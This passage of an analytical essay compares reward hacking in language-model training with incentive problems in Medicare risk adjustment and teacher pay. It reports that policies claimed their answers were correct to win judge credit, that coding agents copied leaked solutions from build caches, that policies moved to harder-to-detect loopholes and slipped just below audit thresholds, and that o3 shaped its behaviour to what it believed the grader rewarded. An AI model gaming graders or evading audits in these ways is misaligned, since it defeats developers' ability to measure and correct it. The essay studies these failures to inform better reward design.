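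Rewriting a judge's instructions can expose a large exploit. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes policies that earned credit by claiming that their answers were correct. When the researchers told the judge to ignore such claims and quote supporting text for each criterion about content, one rubric score fell from 0.83 to 0.40, which shows how much of it had depended on unsupported credit. But the judge was regrading existing answers. A policy trained under the stricter instructions might learn to include text that looks like support.

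In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to search the web and write research reports, and revised the scoring criteria throughout training. At each step, a language model compared several of the policy's reports on the same question and wrote new criteria, including penalties for any exploits it found, such as copying source passages word for word to make citations look more precise. Training with these changing criteria raised the average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. This gain reflects the whole training method, so it doesn't show how much the penalties contributed or whether later exploits became rarer.

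The procedure may also delete rules that are still needed. To limit the number of rules, Shao and colleagues deleted any added rule on which all the reports received the same score. If the policy stopped copying, every report would pass the rule against copying, and the procedure would delete that rule. The policy could then start copying again until the language model detected the copying and wrote a new rule. Wolf and colleagues' best method avoided this kind of problem by keeping the labels from every round. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training starts.

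Some exploits are easier to remove because they depend on a specific leak. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that coding agents found copies of the correct solution in places such as build folders and package caches. In one early run, they did this in 12 per cent of all attempts at one set of tasks and in 43 per cent of the attempts that earned a reward. The developers removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files. On another set of tasks, training had repeatedly collapsed, partly because the grader allowed invalid tool use. After the developers tightened the checks, training remained stable for 100 steps. This stability is encouraging but weak evidence, because a policy can also earn a stable reward from an exploit that nobody has noticed.

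### A long sequence of patches

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of repeated correction, using simulated regulations in place of a reward model. The researchers built 72 environments, 32 of them based on real rules whose loopholes regulators later closed. A language model proposed strategies, and a simulator scored the results. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it, and any later strategy that broke this rule earned nothing.

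In the environments based on real rules, the policy rediscovered 61 per cent of the loopholes that regulators had closed, without being asked to look for them. The added rules often blocked only the obvious version of a loophole. As the rules accumulated, the policy kept moving to loopholes that were harder to detect.

This is the clearest evidence that exploitation can keep changing form, but the setting made this unusually likely. The policy could read every added rule, whereas a policy trained on a corrected reward model normally receives only the resulting score. Training also gave an extra reward to any strategy that beat the previous best score, which encouraged continued searching after each loophole closed. Even with an endless series of loopholes, the total harm could fall if each new one did less damage than the one before.

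## What incentive theory predicts, and where the two cases differ

Incentive theory predicts that when a payment rewards only part of what the payer wants, people will shift effort toward that part. Brown and colleagues compare this to health plans' shift toward patients who cost less than their risk scores predicted. The theory also gives conditions under which a partial correction to the payment helps or does harm.

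### Paying for one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills but miss curiosity and reasoning. Opponents argued that a fixed salary would be better, and Holmstrom and Milgrom showed this can be true even if the tests are perfectly reliable.

Suppose a teacher spends t₁ hours on basic skills and t₂ on reasoning. The teacher enjoys some teaching, but each hour on one task makes the other more tiring. The personal cost is

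C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 6t₁ − 6t₂.

If the teacher earns a bonus of *a* for each hour's worth of measured results, the teacher spends t₁ = 4 + 4a/3 hours on basic skills and t₂ = 4 − 2a/3 hours on reasoning. With no bonus, each task gets four hours. With a bonus of 3, basic skills get eight hours and reasoning gets two. If an hour on basic skills is worth 1 to the pupils and an hour on reasoning is worth 3, the total value falls from 16 to 14 even though the measured work has doubled.

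When measurement is exact, the best bonus is

a = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra hour on each task. C₁₂ measures how much harder an hour on one task makes the next hour on the other, and C₂₂ measures how quickly reasoning becomes tiring by itself. Here the formula gives 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, so the school would have to pay for worse scores. Since teachers could easily produce worse scores on purpose, the school's best option in practice is to pay no bonus. If the tasks made each other easier, with C₁₂ at −0.5, the best bonus would be 2.5.

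Training a policy has the same mathematical form. In the earlier example with normally distributed features, the KL penalty for raising their averages by m₁ and m₂ is

β(m₁² + m₂² − 2ρm₁m₂) / [2(1 − ρ²)],

which takes the place of the teacher's cost. With a correlation ρ of −0.5, each unit gained on a rewarded feature loses half a unit on the other, as in the teacher's case. Doubling β halves both movements, so β sets the strength of the incentive. But if the unrewarded feature is worth three times as much, training lowers the total value at every β. A higher β only makes the loss smaller.

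### Correcting one of two biases

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI training. In their model, a policy divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, weighting each by a mixture of its reward and its true value. They prove that qualities the reward leaves out get too little effort, and call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug".

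The proof compares the trained policy with an ideal one, so it doesn't show whether a given correction helps. We can use the paper's model to work that out for an invented case. Suppose care, detail and confident presentation each have a real value of 1, and the value from each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The policy has 36 units of effort and gives equal weight to the reward's coefficient on each quality and that quality's real value.

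| Reward's prices for care, detail, confidence | Effort on each | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 3 | 4, 16, 16 | 10.00 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 6, 6, 24 | 9.80 |
| 1, 7, 3 | 1.7, 27.4, 6.9 | 9.17 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10.39 |

If the reward overweights detail and confidence equally, correcting only detail lowers the total from 10.00 to 9.80. The correction frees ten units of effort, and eight of them go to confidence, which already had too much. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. But if detail starts with a weight of 7, the same correction raises the total from 9.17 to 9.80, even though effort on confidence more than triples. Much of the exploitation can therefore shift to another bias while the answers still improve. In this example, the developer gains by correcting the larger bias first and gains most by correcting both.

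### Choosing weights for the behaviour they produce

Medicare uses regression to set payment weights that predict costs as accurately as possible. Glazer and McGuire (2000), in *Optimal Risk Adjustment in Markets with Adverse Selection*, argue instead for choosing weights based on how plans will respond to them. Ellis (2011) illustrates the idea with asthma in *Risk Adjustment*.

Suppose 20 of 100 people have asthma and each costs $500 more than the others, but records show the disease in only ten of them. As in the earlier example of incomplete records, the unrecorded cases raise the base payment, by $56, and lower the regression weight on the diagnosis, to $444. Only half of asthma patients bring in the $444, so the average asthma patient brings in an extra $222 but costs an extra $500. A plan therefore has a reason to offer poor asthma care and let these patients go elsewhere. A weight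 of $1,000 would remove that reason by raising the average extra payment to $500. Medicare could keep total spending the same by lowering the base payment by $56.

However, the higher weight more than doubles what a plan earns by recording the other ten cases. Ellis notes that Glazer and McGuire's approach has proved hard to put into practice, and that policy makers have worried more about upcoding than about the poor care it was meant to prevent.

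If people can manipulate the measured feature, the best weight may be lower than the regression weight. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) gives an example. Before anyone has a reason to manipulate, a regression gives a weight of 1. Using that weight encourages manipulation, which makes the feature less informative. A weight of 0.7 is stable, because a regression on the behaviour it produces gives 0.7 again. The best weight is lower still, say 0.6. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.7 barely affects accuracy on a given set of data, but it reduces manipulation and so improves the data. The designer then has to keep the weight at 0.6, even though a regression on the new data would give 0.75.

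A developer could apply this to features that a policy can easily add, such as citations or safety warnings, by giving them less weight than a regression on fixed test data would, or no weight if adding them takes almost no work. Collecting new labels after each round of training, as in iterated RLHF, is more like searching for the stable weight of 0.7 than for the best weight. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) also recommends reducing the weight on two features if manipulating one makes the other easier to manipulate.

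*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows that equally accurate reward models can produce policies with very different behaviour. The researchers trained small policies against two reward models, one based on Qwen and one on Llama, that were both 79.8 per cent accurate on held-out comparisons. When asked about studies, towns and companies that do not exist, policies trained with the Qwen reward model invented details in 97 to 100 per cent of cases. Those trained with the Llama reward model did so in 17 to 30 per cent, but they left 67 to 98 per cent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. Switching from either reward model to the other would have replaced one serious fault with another without changing the accuracy score.

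Glazer and McGuire (2002) use both criteria. They first restrict the choice to weights that give plans the right incentives, then pick the weights among these that best predict costs. A developer could similarly train a policy on each candidate correction, reject the corrections that produce bad behaviour, and use accuracy on fixed test data only to choose among the rest.

### What a KL penalty can prevent

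A higher β weakens every incentive in the reward, including those the developer doesn't know about. But Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this protection can fail completely. They model the score as true quality plus an error and examine how often extreme errors occur. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than under any exponential distribution.

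Suppose the starting policy's chance of an error above t is 1/t³ with one reward model (the heavy-tailed case) and e⁻ᵗ with another (the exponential case). A new policy gives answers with errors above 1,000 once in a thousand times and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by at least one point in both cases, but the KL divergence is 0.99 in the exponential case and only 0.013 in the heavy-tailed one. If the policy instead gives answers with errors above a million once in a million times, the average score still rises by at least one point, and the KL divergence in the heavy-tailed case falls to 0.00003. Even with a β of 100, the penalty would be less than 0.003 points. Almost all the answers are the same as before, so quality has not improved.

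The theorem proves that such policies exist but does not show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues also found that errors in the two open reward models they tested were consistent with light tails. Their search for high-scoring nonsense found a text that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. The text was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average score by about 0.02 points.

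If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true quality indefinitely. Independence is the doubtful assumption. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large errors on middling ones. The highest scores then go to middling answers that the model overrates, so selecting for ever higher scores returns average quality to where it began. They suspect that some dependence of this kind explains why real reward models are over-optimised even though their errors are light-tailed.

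Capping the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure, but the remaining errors can still do harm. In the Australian example, the scores were only 1 and 2, yet training made the wrong answer more likely.

### Qualities the reward leaves out

A reward can also fail by omitting things its designer cares about, even if it measures everything else accurately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a content recommendation system whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. The reward includes only revenue and engagement quality.

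Suppose the system starts at 1 for revenue and engagement and 7 for the other two, for a total of 16. As it raises revenue and engagement together, the total rises to 20, with all four at 5. If training continues, revenue and engagement reach 7.1 and the others fall to zero, so the total drops to 14.1 even though the reward has risen throughout.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any fixed reward that omits qualities the designer values eventually makes the designer worse off if three conditions hold. Improving one quality must at some point require giving up another, that trade must become steadily less worthwhile, and the omitted qualities must be able to fall far enough. They also show that each round of correction can leave the designer better off if the designer keeps updating the reward to cover the qualities that currently matter most. This works only if the system wastes nothing,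 the system changes slowly compared with the designer's updates, and the designer knows how much each quality matters, including those the reward omits.

Holding the omitted qualities constant also prevents the loss. A KL penalty is a crude version of this, because it discourages both harmful and useful changes.

### Selecting patients and rewriting answers

None of these models distinguishes a health plan from a policy trained with a reward model. But the policy can learn to write answers that it almost never gave before training, while a plan that selects its members can choose only among people who exist, so the policy has more ways to exploit the reward model.

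Best-of-N is closer than reinforcement learning to what a plan does, since it only selects from existing answers. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods by stripping headings and lists from answers and scoring them again. They used the average score of two larger reward models as a stand-in for true quality. With a Qwen policy and a Qwen reward model, formatting accounted for 35 per cent of the excess score after reinforcement learning and none under best-of-N, even with 256 answers to choose from.

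On the other hand, a policy can respond to a correction by writing better answers, whereas a health plan that enrolls different people doesn't make anyone healthier and only changes who pays for whom. A corrected reward is therefore less likely to lead to exploitation alone.

### Profit and gradients

An insurer's managers can read a new formula, work out which patients or diagnoses it will overpay for, and prepare before the first payment arrives. Training can only reinforce answers that the policy has already produced, so a policy is less likely than an insurer to jump straight to an exploit that is very different from its current answers, though it may get there through a series of small changes.

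Training also does not reinforce faults that bring no gain in score. The reward models in Wang and colleagues' experiment gave about the same score whether or not an answer repeated a user's wrong suggestion, although the quality measure rated answers that repeated it 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. Reinforcement learning left the tendency to follow such suggestions almost unchanged, but it increased invented details when the reward model gave them higher scores. A developer might therefore predict which faults a policy will develop by checking which worthless features the corrected reward model still rewards.

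Exploitation can move elsewhere even if the policy has no aim, because Wang and Huang's model requires only that the policy behave as if it were maximising something. The policy's lack of foresight may also matter less in future. In Højmark and colleagues' experiments, late versions of o3 changed their behaviour according to what they believed the grader rewarded, which is closer to how an insurer responds to a payment rule.

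### Changing the rules

Medicare took three years to phase in its latest formula, and the insurance industry disputes the estimates used to argue for further cuts. A language model developer can store every answer, retrain within days and return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This should make lasting displacement less likely in language models, provided the developer notices it. Displacement is easier to notice in Medicare, which can at least estimate its losses in dollars, while a developer has no comparable record of true reward.

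Wang and colleagues tested random audits as a way to detect exploitation. During training, they replaced the reward for a random share of answers with the quality score, minus a fine for large excess scores. A standard economic theory of deterrence predicts that a rare large fine works as well as a frequent small one if the expected fine is the same. In the experiment, however, rare audits with large fines did little better than no audits, and auditing 20 per cent of answers instead of 2 per cent, with a proportionally smaller fine, raised the policy's win rate by about four percentage points.

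One possible reason is that announcing a penalty doesn't deter a policy, which learns from the penalties it receives. But each audit also gave the policy a more accurate reward, so more frequent audits would probably have helped even without a fine. When the researchers audited only answers above a fixed threshold of suspicion, slightly more answers than expected fell just below it. This is weak evidence that the policies were learning to avoid the audit, much as taxpayers report incomes just below a tax threshold.

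### How widely each can search

Each of these training runs scored about 307,000 answers, far more attempts than an insurer could make at redesigning a plan. With so many attempts, the model being trained is more likely to find whatever fault a correction leaves. By the end of training, 41 to 66 per cent of the gain in score had no matching gain in quality. Quality mostly levelled off rather than collapsing, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. However, the models being trained were small, and the reward models used to measure quality may also have had faults.

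The search could become harder to supervise as policies use more tools. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds something to check and that some pairs of tools add more, such as whether the policy used one tool's output correctly in another. If a fifth of pairs need their own check, ten tools require 19 checks and fifty require 295. A developer with one check per tool would then cover 53 per cent of the required checks with ten tools and 17 per cent with fifty. This calculation may be too pessimistic, because a single test of the finished work, such as whether a program gives the right output, can cover many combinations of tools.
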